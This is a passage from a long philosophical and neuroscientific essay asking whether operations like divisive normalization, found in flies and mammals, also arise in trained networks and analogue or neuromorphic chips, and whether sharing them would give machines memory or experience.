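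Other tasks give division no advantage. Safaai, Richards and colleagues (2026), in *When Branch-Local Shunting Helps*, compare a unit that divides, with output E/(1 + E + I), with one that subtracts, where E is excitation and I is inhibition. They prove that a weighted subtraction can reproduce any yes-or-no decision based on a single such ratio:

E / (1 + E + I) > τ exactly when E − ρI > ρ, where ρ = τ / (1 − τ)

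If the threshold τ is ½, the dividing unit's output exceeds it whenever E − I is more than 1. Subtraction can make the same decision, so division has no advantage in a task that needs only that decision. Division can help when a network combines several ratios and the inhibition reliably tracks unwanted changes in signal strength. It can do harm if the inhibition is noisy or if dividing also removes useful information.

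The same group's *Trainable sparse dendritic networks reveal regime-dependent roles for shunting inhibition and morphology* (2026) tested both kinds of unit on image recognition. Division preserved accuracy better when random noise corrupted the pixels, but subtraction preserved it better when the overall strength of the image changed greatly. This is surprising because normalization is best known for discounting overall strength. The network with division did better on another task, in which the training examples themselves varied in strength and contained noise. The better operation therefore depends on the inputs as well as the task.

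### Networks trained to estimate motion

In *Predicting individual neural responses with anatomically constrained task optimization*, Mano, Creamer and colleagues (2021) tested whether training networks on a motion-vision task would produce an operation they had not specified. None of the studies above tested this. They moved panoramic photographs past a simulated fly eye at randomly varying speeds and trained small networks to estimate the speed. Each unit received the last 300 milliseconds of signals from three neighbouring points 5° apart, and training determined how it weighted them over time. The units formed two mirror-image pairs, and the network subtracted one member of each pair from the other.

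After training, one pair responded mainly to moving light edges, like the fly's T4 cells, and the other to moving dark edges, like its T5 cells. As in the fly, each unit had a fast central input and slower inputs on either side, with opposite effects. Nobody had specified any of this, and the pairs might have specialized in slow and fast motion instead.

The split between light and dark appeared with three kinds of unit, and also when the networks had to report only the direction of motion. It also appeared when the experimenters trained the networks on gratings, in which light and dark are symmetrical, so it doesn't require the asymmetry of natural scenes. A simpler explanation is that a detector for one kind of edge misses about half of what happens, and a second detector can cover the rest. Adding a second pair of units more than doubled performance when there was little noise, and further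 pairs added less.

Mano and colleagues trained networks of four independent units, with no mirror-image pairs built in. The best networks still formed two mirror-image pairs and subtracted one member of each pair from the other.

The match with the fly depended on noise. If the two units in a pair respond to rightward motion with 100 and 90, the difference of 10 indicates the direction, but when each response varies randomly by 10%, the difference varies by about 13. Responses of 12 and 2 give the same difference, but it varies by only about 1. Noise in the units' outputs therefore favours units that are highly selective before the subtraction. With little noise, training produced units that responded strongly to light edges moving one way and dark edges moving the other, unlike T4 and T5 cells. Real neurons are noisy, but nobody knows exactly how noisy this part of the fly's brain is.

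The experimenters had also built normalization into the model, so training did not produce it. They had scaled the signals from each strip of the image to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, much as layer normalization would.

The simplest units only added their inputs and applied a threshold, yet they reproduced most of the fly cells' properties. T4 cells seem instead to multiply signals through release from inhibition. Training led to similar responses without requiring the same mechanism, as a proponent of multiple realization would expect.

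*Optimization in Visual Motion Estimation* describes a similar result for mammals, using a network whose connections followed those of the mouse retina. After the network was trained on the direction of moving dots, some of its units resembled starburst cells and direction-selective ganglion cells. But both this network and the fly network started with some of the animal's anatomy, so neither shows what training on the task would produce without it.

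### Networks trained to locate sounds

In *Deep neural network models of sound localization reveal how perception is adapted*, Francl and McDermott (2020) trained networks to locate natural sounds in virtual rooms with echoes and background noise. Each network received the sound through a simulation of human ears. On new sounds, the average error was 4.4° horizontally, ignoring confusions between front and back, and 5.3° vertically.

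Francl and McDermott then tested the networks, which they hadn't fitted to any human data, with classic experiments on human hearing. Like people, the networks relied mainly on timing differences for low-pitched sounds and loudness differences for high-pitched ones. The networks also showed the precedence effect, in which people hear two clicks that come from different places a short time apart as a single click at the location of the first.

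To find out where these similarities came from, they trained new networks in altered environments. Networks trained without echoes did not show the precedence effect. This makes sense because an echo arrives later than the direct sound and from a misleading direction, so in a room with echoes, relying on the first arrival helps locate the source. Networks trained without background noise or without natural sounds were also less like people overall.

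These results are good evidence that the task and the environment can explain much of human spatial hearing, but much weaker evidence about the neural operation involved. The networks must compare the signals from the two ears, but we can't tell from their answers whether they use anything like a coincidence detector. Francl and McDermott offer no hypothesis about circuits, and they built normalization layers into the networks.

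Chen, Yang and Wang (2026), in *What and where manifolds emerge and align with perception*, found that networks trained only to locate sounds also learned to separate them by type of voice and amount of reverberation. The networks arranged locations into a map with some sounds but not others, so learning to locate sounds doesn't always produce a map like the barn owl's.

### A network with the fly's wiring

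Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024) copied anatomy much more closely in *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*. Their model has 45,669 neurons of 64 types and about 1.5 million connections. The fly's connectome determined which neurons connect and by how many synapses, and data on chemical messengers and receptors determined whether each connection excites or inhibits. That left only 734 unknown parameters, such as how quickly each type of cell responds.

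Lappalainen and colleagues trained 50 versions of the model to estimate the motion at each point in video clips. A second network read the estimate from the model's activity at a single instant, so it couldn't detect motion by itself. They then compared the model cells with recordings from 26 earlier studies. Taken together, the models predicted the correct preference for light or dark in all 32 cell types for which it was known. They also predicted that T4 and T5 cells would be direction-selective and that the cells providing their input would not.

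To separate the effects of wiring and training, the researchers gave the 734 unknowns random values. The model still predicted preferences for light and dark well, but not direction selectivity. Trained models that included only which cell types connect made poor predictions, so training didn't make up for poor anatomical data. The task was enough to separate light from dark in Mano and colleagues' networks, whereas the wiring was nearly enough here. The two results are compatible if natural selection shaped the wiring to suit the task.

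Even with the same wiring and task, a network can perform almost equally well with part of its mechanism reversed. In the fly, one subtype of T4 cell responds to upward motion. The corresponding model cell preferred upward motion in some versions of the model, preferred downward motion in others, and had no preference in the rest. The average error on the task was 5.297 for the upward group and 5.316 for the downward group, a difference of less than half a percent. The reversal occurred when two inhibitory input cells, Mi4 and Mi9, exchanged their preferences for light and dark.

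The model neurons also only add their inputs, with a threshold at each synapse, so they can't multiply them as real T4 cells seem to. They suppressed responses to motion in the non-preferred direction but didn't enhance responses to motion in the preferred direction, whereas the fly's cells did enhance them in tests with larger spots. The model therefore shows that the fly's wiring can support direction selectivity without multiplication.

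Pei, Lappalainen and colleagues (2024) report in *Task choice influences single-neuron tuning predictions in connectome-constrained modeling* that the training task affects the predicted properties of single neurons. Nishiura (2025) trained a network with the fly's wiring to predict its next visual input, without motion labels, and partly reproduced the selectivity of T4 and T5 cells. Beiran and Litwin-Kumar (2025), in *Predicting neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks*, are developing a theory of the range of activity that one wiring diagram allows.

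### Does the task select the operation?

Trained networks suggest an argument that could strengthen the case that digital hardware can share these operations. An artificial network trained only to do a task well comes to perform an operation that animals also perform. Since nobody specified the operation, training on the task must have produced it, and any material that could be adapted to the task would probably end up with the same operation. Trained networks also don't descend from an animal ancestor, so common descent can't explain the similarity, as it might for apparent convergence between animals. Researchers can also train thousands of networks and count how often the operation appears, whereas they can't rerun evolution.

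*No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience* (Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete, 2022) examines grid cells, neurons near the mammalian hippocampus that fire when an animal reaches any of a set of places arranged in a triangular lattice. Grid cells may help an animal with path integration, keeping track of its position by adding up its own movements. Several groups had reported that networks trained on path integration develop grid cells, which suggested that the task explains why brains have them.

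Schaeffer and his co-authors trained more than 11,000 networks to track their position in a simulated square 2.2 metres wide. Most learned to do so with an error of less than 10 centimetres. Few developed anything like grid cells, even though a single lattice-like unit was enough for a network to count as having them, and the search concentrated on settings close to those that had worked before.

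The outcome depended on how the designers encoded position in the output the network was trained to produce. Grid cells didn't develop when the output was ordinary coordinates, or when each output unit responded most at one place and gradually less around it. Lattices appeared when each output unit's response had a peak surrounded by a trough, a shape made by subtracting one softmax from another. A closely related shape rarely produced lattices, even at settings where theory predicted that it should. The peak width the designers chose also fixed the spacing of the lattice. Individual networks almost always had one spacing, whereas the brain has several, each about 1.4 times the last. Schaeffer and colleagues conclude that the designers had in effect built grid cells into the training target.

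Sorscher, Mel and colleagues, in *A unified theory for the computational and mechanistic origins of grid cells*, defend the networks with a mathematical theory of when lattices form. They argue that hexagonal grids arise in networks trained on path integration whose firing rates can't be negative, and that the trained networks fit recordings from real neurons better than hand-designed models do. The constraint is natural, since firing rates in brains can't be negative either. It is harder to justify giving the output units a trough around their peak response, because the hippocampal cells they represent don't show one.

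The critics argued again in *Disentangling Fact from Grid Cell Fiction in Trained Deep Path Integrators* (2023) that grid cells almost never appear unless researchers insert them by means unrelated to path integration. The results from both sides imply that path integration isn't enough by itself for grid cells to appear. The two sides disagree about whether the extra conditions reflect how brains work or were chosen because they produce grid cells. A better fit to brain recordings may not settle this. *Model-brain comparison using inter-animal transforms* (2025) describes the concern that the flexible methods researchers use to match networks to brains can't reliably distinguish mechanisms.

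The critique applies less strongly to Mano and colleagues' motion networks. These were trained to estimate speed or direction, a target that does not specify separate detectors for light and dark, and the split still appeared when the target, the images and the units were changed. The task favoured the split in networks with thresholds and few units, and the units needed noise to become as selective as the fly's, so the result does not show that the task alone selects the operation. But none of these conditions is unique to living tissue, so the result is evidence that digital hardware can share the operation.

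Trained networks provide no comparable evidence for divisive normalization, the operation with the strongest support in animals. In each of these studies, researchers either built it in or trained the network explicitly to produce it. A better test would train networks without normalization layers to recognize odours at many concentrations, using simulated receptor neurons like the fly's. Researchers could then repeat Olsen and colleagues' experiment with private and public odours on the trained units. As with grid cells, they would need to vary the noise, the type of unit and the form of the target, and report how often division appeared.

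## Running these operations on chips

The trained networks are programs, and an ordinary digital processor runs them by calculating each unit's response as a number, step by step. Engineers can also build an operation into an analogue or neuromorphic chip. In an analogue chip, voltages and currents vary continuously, and the designer arranges the transistors so that the currents follow the equation. A neuromorphic chip is laid out more like a nervous system, with many simple units that hold their own memory and send one another spikes. Step 4 of the argument about silicon, that silicon can perform the operation, is easier to defend for some of these chips than for others.

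### A retina made of transistors

*A Silicon Model of Early Visual Processing* (Mead and Mahowald, 1988) describes a silicon retina, an analogue chip with 48 × 48 pixels. Each pixel has a light sensor whose voltage is proportional to the logarithm of the light intensity. A network of resistors connects each pixel to its six neighbours, much as gap junctions connect horizontal cells. An amplifier produces the pixel's output, the difference between the sensor's voltage and the network's voltage at that point.

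The network calculates an average without any arithmetic. Current flows from each sensor into the network and between neighbouring points, and at every point the currents in and out must balance. In a single row of pixels, where each has two neighbours, this fixes the network's voltage V at:

V = (GP + gV₁ + gV₂) / (G + 2g)

P is the sensor's voltage, V₁ and V₂ are the network's voltages at the neighbouring points, G is the conductance between sensor and network, and g is the conductance between neighbours. If G is half of g, a sensor's influence on the network halves with each pixel of distance. Six pixels in the middle of a long row, with an edge between the third and fourth, then give:

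| | Dim | Dim | Dim | Bright | Bright | Bright |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor | 10 | 10 | 10 | 22 | 22 | 22 |
| Network | 11 | 12 | 14 | 18 | 20 | 21 |
| Difference | −1 | −2 | −4 | 4 | 2 | 1 |

The output dips on the dim side of the edge and peaks on the bright side, as in the horseshoe crab. Far from the edge, the output returns to zero, whereas the crab's neurons keep signalling the overall brightness.

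Because the sensors take logarithms, subtracting voltages amounts to dividing light intensities. A spot of intensity 200 where the network's average corresponds to 100 gives log 200 − log 100, or about 0.3. A spot of 2,000 where the average corresponds to 1,000 gives the same result. The chip therefore responds to the ratio between a point's light intensity and that of its surroundings. Its output is the logarithm of this ratio, and it has no constant σ to keep responses to dim light small, so it doesn't quite implement the normalization equation.

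Mead and Mahowald compared the chip with recordings from animals in three ways. After a sudden flash, a pixel and a bipolar cell of the mudpuppy, a salamander, both responded strongly and then more weakly, with a greater drop for larger flashes. Brighter backgrounds shifted the response curves of both towards higher intensities. Across different positions of an edge, a pixel's output had much the same dip and peak as the firing of a cat's ganglion cell. The responses were similar in shape, but nobody fitted one equation to both the chip and animal data. The pixel's response to a flash took about 50 milliseconds and the mudpuppy cell's took about two seconds. The shifted curves show steady responses to a small disc for the chip, but peak responses to flashes across the whole field for the mudpuppy.

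The chip's wiring also differs from the retina's in that its network never feeds back to the light sensors, whereas horizontal cells change how much glutamate the cones release. Weiskopf adds that the two respond to different interventions, because a drug that blocks transmitter release would not affect a silicon retina. Like the crab's eye, the chip shares lateral inhibition with the vertebrate eye in a loose sense.

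Later designs came closer to gain control. *Adaptive Retina with Center-Surround Receptive Field* (Liu and Boahen, 1995) models how light receptors adapt to the background. *Analog VLSI Cellular Implementation of the Boundary Contour System* (Cauwenberghs and Waskiewicz) implements local inhibition and edge detection inspired by the visual cortex on an analogue chip. The chip in *A silicon retina that reproduces signals in the optic nerve* (Zaghloul and Boahen, 2006) adapts to light level and contrast by locally changing the strength of its artificial synapses. *Tau-cell-based Analog Silicon Retina with Spatio-Temporal Filtering and Contrast Gain Control* (Phillip, Jainwal and colleagues, 2023) presents a more recent circuit of this kind.

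### Dividing a current

A few transistors can carry out the normalization equation itself. At very low currents, the current through a transistor grows exponentially with its control voltage, which is the property that the silicon retina uses to take logarithms. Suppose three transistors have to share a fixed total current γ. Each takes a share proportional to the exponential of its own voltage, as in softmax. If the voltages are the logarithms of three inputs x₁, x₂ and x₃, the exponentials undo the logarithms, and the first transistor carries:

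γx₁ / (x₁ + x₂ + x₃)

Suppose x₁ is the cell's own drive, x₂ is the pool and x₃ is the constant σ. Doubling every voltage squares every input, which gives an exponent of 2. With a drive of 20, a pool of 20 and a σ of 10, a total current of 100 splits in proportion to the squares, 400 to 400 to 100, and the first transistor carries 44.4. If the pool falls to zero, its share passes to the other two transistors and the first transistor's current rises to 80.

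Real transistors differ slightly from one another, and their currents are noisy and vary with temperature, so the answer would be only roughly 44.4. According to a comparison by Sarpeshkar, cited in Chirimuuta's *Neuromorphic Computing and Practical Medium Dependence* (2026), analogue circuits can in principle use far less energy and far fewer components than digital ones, but digital circuits keep the signal much cleaner.

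### The fly's wiring on a chip

Most neuromorphic hardware is digital, though the BrainScaleS systems use analogue circuits. Intel's Loihi 2 research chip is digital. *Neuromorphic Simulation of Drosophila Melanogaster Brain Connectome on Loihi 2* (Wang, Theilman and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulation of an adult fruit fly's whole brain, with about 140,000 neurons and 50 million synapses, on 12 of these chips. Merging synapses that join the same two neurons left about 15 million connections. In a test with little activity, the chips simulated one second of the fly's time in 0.05 seconds, compared with 4.4 seconds for the standard software. When every neuron fired 40 times a second, the chips needed 5.8 seconds.

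Ye (2026), in *FPGAFly*, fitted a larger network onto a single FPGA, a digital chip whose logic can be reconfigured after manufacture. The network covers the brain and nerve cord of a male fly, with 166,700 neurons and 25.6 million connections. The chip processes 42 neurons at a time and took an average of 87 milliseconds to simulate 100 milliseconds.

Both projects use the same simple model neuron:

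dv/dt = (g − v) / 20 ms

dg/dt = −g / 5 ms

Here v is the neuron's voltage above its resting level and g is its input. Each arriving spike adds a fixed weight to g, positive for excitation and negative for inhibition, and the neuron fires when v passes 7 millivolts. The model neuron's membrane leaks at a fixed rate, so inhibition can only subtract from the input and can't divide a signal by making the membrane leakier. The model also has no release from inhibition like that of the T4 cells, and no synapses that weaken with use. So a chip can run all the fly's wiring and still lack the mechanisms by which the fly seems to normalize odours and multiply motion signals. A large network of subtracting neurons might normalize anyway, but neither Wang and colleagues, who stimulated about 20 sugar-sensing neurons, nor Ye, who showed the network handwritten digits, tested for that.

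Rosen, Gaurav and Yi (2026), in *Small-scale neural simulation of Caenorhabditis elegans on Loihi-2 using NeuroML2Loihi*, simulated all 302 neurons of a roundworm on one Loihi 2 chip. They checked the results against a conventional simulation rather than recordings from worms, so agreement shows that the chip runs the model faithfully but not that the model represents the worm accurately. The model neurons fire spikes, although Wang and colleagues describe the worm's nervous system as non-spiking.

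### Rounding, time steps and order

A digital processor that handles only whole numbers can approximate the same normalization. It multiplies 100 by 400 to get 40,000, adds 100, 400 and 400 to get 900, and divides the first result by the second. It discards the remainder, so the answer is 44 instead of 44.4. The order of the steps matters because dividing 400 by 900 first gives zero, which makes the final answer zero too. A programmer can recover the lost decimal by working in tenths, though an error of 0.4 spikes per second is already much smaller than the ordinary variability of a neuron.

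Feedback is more delicate. In the feedback version of normalization, the summed output lowers a shared gain g. For two cells with inputs of 20, the gain's target is 1 − 8g, so it settles at 1/9. A physical circuit moves towards this value continuously, but a processor has to move in steps. If it covers a fraction h of the gap between the gain and its target at each step, the new gain is g + h(1 − 9g), and each cell's response is 400 times the gain:

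| h | Start | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0 | 40 | 44 | 44.4 | 44.4 |
| 0.25 | 0 | 100 | −25 | 131 | −64 |

With the larger step, the processor overshoots by more each time. If the program replaces negative gains with zero, the response alternates between 0 and 100 indefinitely. Smaller steps prevent this but increase the rounding error. Suppose the step h is 0.01 and the processor stores the gain to two decimal places. Once the gain reaches 0.06, the next change is less than 0.005 and rounds to zero, so the response stays at 24. A feedforward calculation at the same precision gives a gain of 0.11 and a response of 44.

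Serial updating causes a different problem, because the order of updates can change the result. For example, two cells might each fire 50 times a second alone, with each cell's rate reduced by twice the other's. If both start silent and the processor updates the first cell first, that cell rises to 50 and the second stays at zero. Updating the second cell first reverses the result. If the processor updates both together, they both alternate between 0 and 50 indefinitely. In a feedforward circuit, the order makes no difference because the inputs stay fixed while the processor updates the cells.

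Capping values caused difficulties in the fly simulations. Ye's chip caps each neuron's input after every arriving spike, so the result depends on the order in which spikes arrive. If the cap is 10 and the input is 8, adding 5 and then subtracting 5 gives 5, because the sum is capped at 10, while subtracting first gives 8. Ye therefore had the chip deliver spikes in a fixed order. On Loihi 2, Wang and colleagues had to cap 1,091 connection weights. These were only 0.007% of the total, but capping them raised the firing rates of one group of neurons.

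Ye also compared ways of storing each neuron's state in fewer bits. One 24-bit format reproduced only 42% of the spikes exactly, but the activity of the whole population still had correlations above 0.99 with the original, and none of the network's 10,000 answers about handwritten digits changed. A cruder 24-bit format, which Ye had tuned for accuracy, removed 63% of the spikes and changed 987 answers, yet accuracy rose from 86.9% to 87.8%. A good score on a task is therefore poor evidence that a chip has preserved what the neurons were doing.

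Time steps also limit coincidence detection. Wang and colleagues used steps of 1 millisecond in their fastest runs and 0.1 milliseconds in the others. A sound reaches a person's two ears at most about 0.7 milliseconds apart, so the longer step would be too coarse for a model that located sounds by comparing arrival times. Even the shorter step is about five times the 21-microsecond difference that a gerbil can detect. This limit comes from the chosen settings, and a digital circuit built for the purpose could use much finer steps.

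### Calculating a division and performing one

Mead and Mahowald wrote both of "simulating" the brain's computations and of realizing neural functions. Realizing is the stronger claim, and it seems fair for an analogue chip. When the pool becomes active in the three-transistor circuit, an actual current falls from 80 to 44, much as a neuron's firing does.

No such quantity shrinks in a digital processor. The processor stores 80 as 1010000 and 44 as 101100, and the second pattern isn't physically 45% smaller than the first. One can therefore object that the processor only calculates what a normalizing circuit would do. Matching the circuit's answers isn't enough to meet this objection, because a chip could do that by looking up every response in a stored table, without dividing anything. Cao (2022), in *Multiple realizability and the spirit of functionalism*, warns against confusing a process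 with its outputs, which can take many forms because people can translate them.

Chirimuuta's doubts about taking neural models literally support the objection. If the normalization equation is only a simplified description of what the fly's circuit does, and the circuit doesn't carry out a formal system (a set of rules for manipulating symbols), then a processor that evaluates the equation is manipulating that description.

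The argument that digital hardware can perform normalization starts from what kind of operation normalization is. Gualtiero Piccinini, whose view Chirimuuta discusses, contrasts computing with catching mice. A mousetrap can be made of many things, but it must be able to hold a mouse, whereas a computation makes no such demand on its material. If normalization is just the dependence of a response on a drive and a pool, it is a computation in this sense. The digital version also involves real causes, since changing the stored number for the pool changes the stored number for the response as the equation requires.

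I think whether a chip performs these operations or only simulates them depends less on whether it is analogue or digital than on what its inputs and outputs are connected to. A digital hearing aid that turns down loud sounds controls gain, and it would be odd to call this only a simulation, because the wearer hears a quieter sound. Similarly, if a processor replaced the inhibition of a fly's receptor neurons by measuring their activity and reducing their transmitter release by the amount the equation gives, the projection neurons would respond to a masked odour as they did before. The processor would do what the inhibition did. The same program running on recorded data would only predict those responses.

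A processor used for a real task must also finish in time. Cao notes that speed is part of what defines many mental functions, since they have to keep pace with other processes and with the world. When Ye showed the fly network a continuous all-white image, the chip took 108 milliseconds to simulate every 100 milliseconds. This delay doesn't make the simulation worse, but a robot steered by the chip at that speed would fall further and further behind.

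### Cao's argument about the whole neuron

A chip that takes over one operation still does much less than a neuron. Cao considers multiple realizability much less plausible than Putnam did, now that neuroscientists know how much brains do besides sending spikes. Her argument is about function, and she doesn't claim that living tissue has a special ingredient. A part's function limits what it can be made of, and the more functions it combines, the fewer materials will work. If one material in ten could meet each of three unrelated requirements, only one in a thousand could meet all three.

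Neurons combine many functions because their signalling evolved from chemistry that cells already used to stay alive. ATP supplies cells with energy, but neurons and astrocytes, a type of non-neuronal brain cell, also use it as a signal. Nitric oxide, the gas that helps strengthen synapses in the octopus, spreads through tissue and isn't confined to the connections between neurons. Astrocytes help regulate synapses, and in fruit flies they directly control some behaviour, including startle responses. A substitute for a neuron would have to send and detect these chemical signals as well as spikes.

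A chip that replaced a neuron would have to change as the neuron does. Zenon Pylyshyn imagined replacing brain cells with chips that gave the same output for every input, and thought the person would go on speaking as before. Cao replies that the output should include changes inside the cell, because these alter how the cell will respond later. She thinks this plasticity may matter even in tasks that last a fraction of a second, for adaptation and for keeping the system stable.

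A programmer could try to simulate the chemistry too, but Cao points out that simulating two interacting proteins for less than a millisecond already takes an enormous amount of computation. Chirimuuta builds on this with an argument about energy efficiency. An arm held at any of eight distinguishable angles signals three bits, compared with one bit if it can only be up or down. A system gets the most from its material by using such specific properties, which are hard to reproduce in another material. Because brains use a lot of energy, she concludes that they probably evolved to work this way, and that inorganic hardware can't feasibly match everything they do. She acknowledges that nobody has yet estimated how much computation simulating a circuit's chemistry would require, so it isn't known whether the obstacle is today's energy supply or something more permanent.

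The main weakness of the argument is that some of what a neuron does may not matter to the capacity in question. Cao quotes Chirimuuta's earlier remark that living systems keep their functions steady while their parts constantly change, as a tornado keeps its shape. If so, the pattern that matters may be coarser than the chemistry, and another material might share it. Cao doubts that such patterns are multiply realizable, but she can't rule this out without showing which details a given capacity depends on.

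She limits her doubts to the whole collection of states and processes in a normally functioning brain. She is "agnostic, or even optimistic" about very specific capacities tested under restricted conditions, because far fewer properties matter there. She counts some artificial networks for vision and hearing as relatively successful alternative realizations of such capacities.

A single canonical operation is narrower still. To normalize, a system needs a drive, a pool and a way for the pool to divide the response, and a handful of transistors can supply all three. Similarly, an electronic neuron has restored a lobster's digestive rhythm. Cao's argument therefore gives little reason to reject step 4, as long as the operation is only what the equation describes. A stricter definition might also require the circuit to retune its own constants as conditions change. That is harder to do on a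 chip, but Zaghloul and Boahen's retina chip already does some of it.

Her argument counts against the bolder inference that a chip with enough canonical operations would amount to a neuron or a brain. In a neuron, a molecule such as ATP takes part in several processes at once, so a change in the cell's energy supply can alter its signalling. On a chip, separate circuits for inhibition, division and coincidence detection could each work perfectly without being linked in that way.

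## From shared operations to minds

A neuron that divides its input by the activity of its neighbours doesn't see, remember or feel anything. Yet step 5 of the argument about silicon places mental kinds, such as memory and pain, at the same level as operations like division. If that step fails, chips could share every canonical operation with flies and cats and still have no mental states.

### Suppression under anaesthesia

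Anaesthesia can test whether a canonical operation is enough for experience on its own, because an operation that continues in an unconscious animal can't be enough. Much of what physiologists know about suppression in the visual cortex comes from anaesthetized animals. *The Nature of Shared Cortical Variability* reports recordings from anaesthetized cats that were shown superimposed gratings, the usual stimuli for measuring cross-orientation suppression. *Size tuning of neural response variability in laminar circuits* reports the effects of stimulus size in anaesthetized macaques.

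*Continuous flash suppression responses in mouse visual cortex* describes a direct test in which mice saw a target with one eye and a conflicting image with the other. In people, this procedure can keep the target out of awareness, and researchers once linked changes in neural activity during such conflicts directly to conscious perception. But when the experimenters anaesthetized five of the mice with isoflurane and xylazine, the conflicting image still reduced the responses of 127 target-selective cells by about one standard deviation. *Binocular Flash Suppression in the Primary Visual Cortex* (Bahmani, Murayama and colleagues, 2014) reports a small, similar effect in both awake and anaesthetized macaques.

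Conflict between the eyes probably has a different mechanism from conflict between gratings in one eye, as the adaptation experiments in cats suggested. For ordinary normalization, we have to compare separate studies. *Normalization in mouse primary visual cortex* (Zayyad, Maunsell and MacLean, 2023) found that the strength of normalization varies among neurons in awake mice much as it does in cats and macaques.

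Whether an "anaesthetized" animal is unconscious depends on the drug. *Population coding of figure and ground in natural image patches* notes that isoflurane causes loss of consciousness, whereas fentanyl relieves pain without doing so. *Contextual modulation of sensitivity to naturalistic image structure in macaque V2* used sufentanil, a related opioid, in monkeys paralysed by a second drug. Recordings under opioids are therefore weaker evidence than the mouse recordings under isoflurane.

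Isoflurane also changes the operation somewhat. According to *Emergence of transformation-tolerant representations of visual objects in rat lateral extrastriate cortex*, earlier work found that isoflurane and urethane weaken suppression by surrounding patterns, while this suppression stays strong under fentanyl. Isoflurane and urethane alter the balance of excitation and inhibition in the cortex, and the weaker suppression may be a side effect of that, so it doesn't necessarily mean that surround suppression and consciousness go together.

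The eye is a cleaner test because it can work without a brain. In Ratliff and Hartline's experiments, horseshoe crab eyes still exaggerated edges through lateral inhibition after being removed from the animal. *Normalization as a canonical neural computation* notes that the normalization model of the LGN resembles earlier models of contrast gain control in the retina. Unless an isolated eye has experiences, neither lateral inhibition nor this kind of gain control is sufficient for experience.

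Even in an awake brain, much of the processing is unconscious. Gidon, Aru and Larkum (2025) observe in *Does neural computation feel like something?* that experience arises only from certain levels of the brain's hierarchy of computations, and that nobody knows why those levels differ.

### Whether experience needs normalization

Normalization could be necessary for experience even though it also occurs without experience. *A Normalization Model of Attentional Modulation of Single Unit Responses* gives one reason to take this possibility seriously. In its model, attention changes sensory neurons' responses only through normalization, and the model reproduces the main effects physiologists have measured. If the model is right and some experiences depend on attention, an animal without normalization would lack those experiences or have different ones.

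Testing this would require removing the division from an awake brain while leaving the rest working, which nobody knows how to do. Drugs that block GABA across the cortex can provoke epileptic activity, so if an animal lost consciousness after receiving one, a seizure would explain the loss as well as the missing division would.

A positive result would also need careful interpretation, because normalization might keep signals within a usable range without being part of what makes a state conscious. Similarly, people lose consciousness within seconds when blood stops reaching the brain, but few would say that experience consists of blood flow.

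### Minds as arrangements of operations

A defender of step 5 can accept all this and say that a mind consists of many canonical operations arranged in the right way. On this view, no single operation has to be conscious or remember anything, just as no single transistor in a chess computer has to play chess.

Adding a connection can give a circuit a simple memory without changing the operation each unit performs. Suppose that two units, A and B, each fire one time step after receiving a signal, and that A excites B. If a signal reaches A at step 0, A fires at step 1, B fires at step 2, and then both fall silent. If B also excites A, the activity circulates indefinitely, so the pair keeps a record that a signal once arrived.

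The example helps the defender, but it also shows that evidence about operations isn't evidence about arrangements. Finding the same unit in a fly and a monkey would not show whether either animal had the loop. An argument from shared operations to shared minds must also show that the arrangement is shared, and the evidence for that is much weaker. The mouse's motion circuit performs its steps in a different order from the fly's. In the octopus's vertical lobe, most of the small cells receive one input each, while the fly's Kenyon cells combine several. The best case for a shared arrangement is the similarity between the insect central complex and the vertebrate basal ganglia, but biologists still dispute the origin and extent of that similarity.

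The defender could reply that bees, octopuses and people all remember, even if their circuits differ. That may well be true, but then memory belongs to a level above the arrangements, and the animals' shared use of normalization no longer supports the argument.

The arrangement must also be independent of tissue, which doesn't follow from the independence of its parts. In *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, the neuroscientist Anil Seth (2025) discusses measures of whether a high-level description of a system is closed, meaning that lower-level details would not improve its predictions. These measures could help test whether the arrangement is independent of tissue.

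Suppose a pool's total activity is 20 and the normalization equation predicts a response of 44. The total could come from two cells firing at 10 or from one cell firing at 20. If the response is 44 in both cases, now and on later trials, the total is enough to predict it. But if the single cell exhausts its synapses and the next response is 55, the total is no longer enough, and a chip that tracked only totals would get that response wrong.

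Olsen and colleagues' model of the fly comes close to passing such a test. It used two measured quantities to predict responses to new odours, and its predictions were so accurate that finer detail could have added little. Nobody has shown anything similar for a whole memory system. Seth notes that the design of conventional computers guarantees closure, but that living systems may partly or wholly lack it.

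*The case for Claude and ChatGPT having subjective experiences*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues from shared parts to minds, citing evidence that brains and artificial networks learn similar functions and representations. Such similarities are a reason to check whether the parts are also arranged alike. They can't establish experience, because the retina also shares representations with the visual cortex and presumably has no experiences of its own.

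### Memory without feeling

"Mental kind" covers both capacities, such as memory, and felt states, such as pain. The argument is more likely to succeed for capacities. Seth treats intelligence as a matter of what a system can do, so a sufficiently accurate simulation of an intelligent process may itself be intelligent. For example, a computer that simulates a game of chess has played one. The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith similarly suggests in *Studies on animal minds suggest consciousness is not computation* that the make-up of nervous systems may matter a great deal to feeling but less to cognition.

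Ned Block, another philosopher, made a similar distinction in a January 2026 interview with the physicist Sean Carroll. A machine that carries out the computations involved in reasoning is arguably reasoning, but a computer can simulate freezing without any liquid turning solid. Block thinks we don't know whether experience is more like reasoning or more like freezing.

Block distinguishes access consciousness from phenomenal consciousness. A mental state has access consciousness if its information is available throughout the mind for deciding, reporting and solving problems. It has phenomenal consciousness if there is something it is like to be in it. Block thinks machines might have access consciousness without phenomenal consciousness, and that some simple animals might have phenomenal consciousness with little access consciousness.

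Silicon looks promising for a capacity like memory. A robot that records where it found a charging point and returns there the next day has done part of what a bee does when it returns to a flower. But a mental kind has to support generalizations, and storage alone supports few. If animal memories fade, interfere with one another and change when recalled, while files on a disk do none of these things, psychologists will learn little about memory by studying disks. A programmer could add fading and interference to a machine, and researchers would then have to test how much else its memory had in common with an animal's.

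Behaviour alone doesn't show that a system has even a particular mental capacity. Block imagines a machine that holds a conversation by looking up each reply in a table that people filled in beforehand. If the other speaker can choose among 1,000 remarks at each turn, a conversation of ten turns requires about 10³⁰ entries, so nobody could build the machine. In principle, though, it could reply as sensibly as a person without working anything out. Someone who attributes memory or reasoning to a chip therefore has to look inside it, and canonical operations are among the things to look for.

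Remembering a childhood holiday also feels like something. A chip might store the facts, connect them with other facts and use them well, and we still wouldn't know whether it felt anything.

### Electrical rhythms in flies and people

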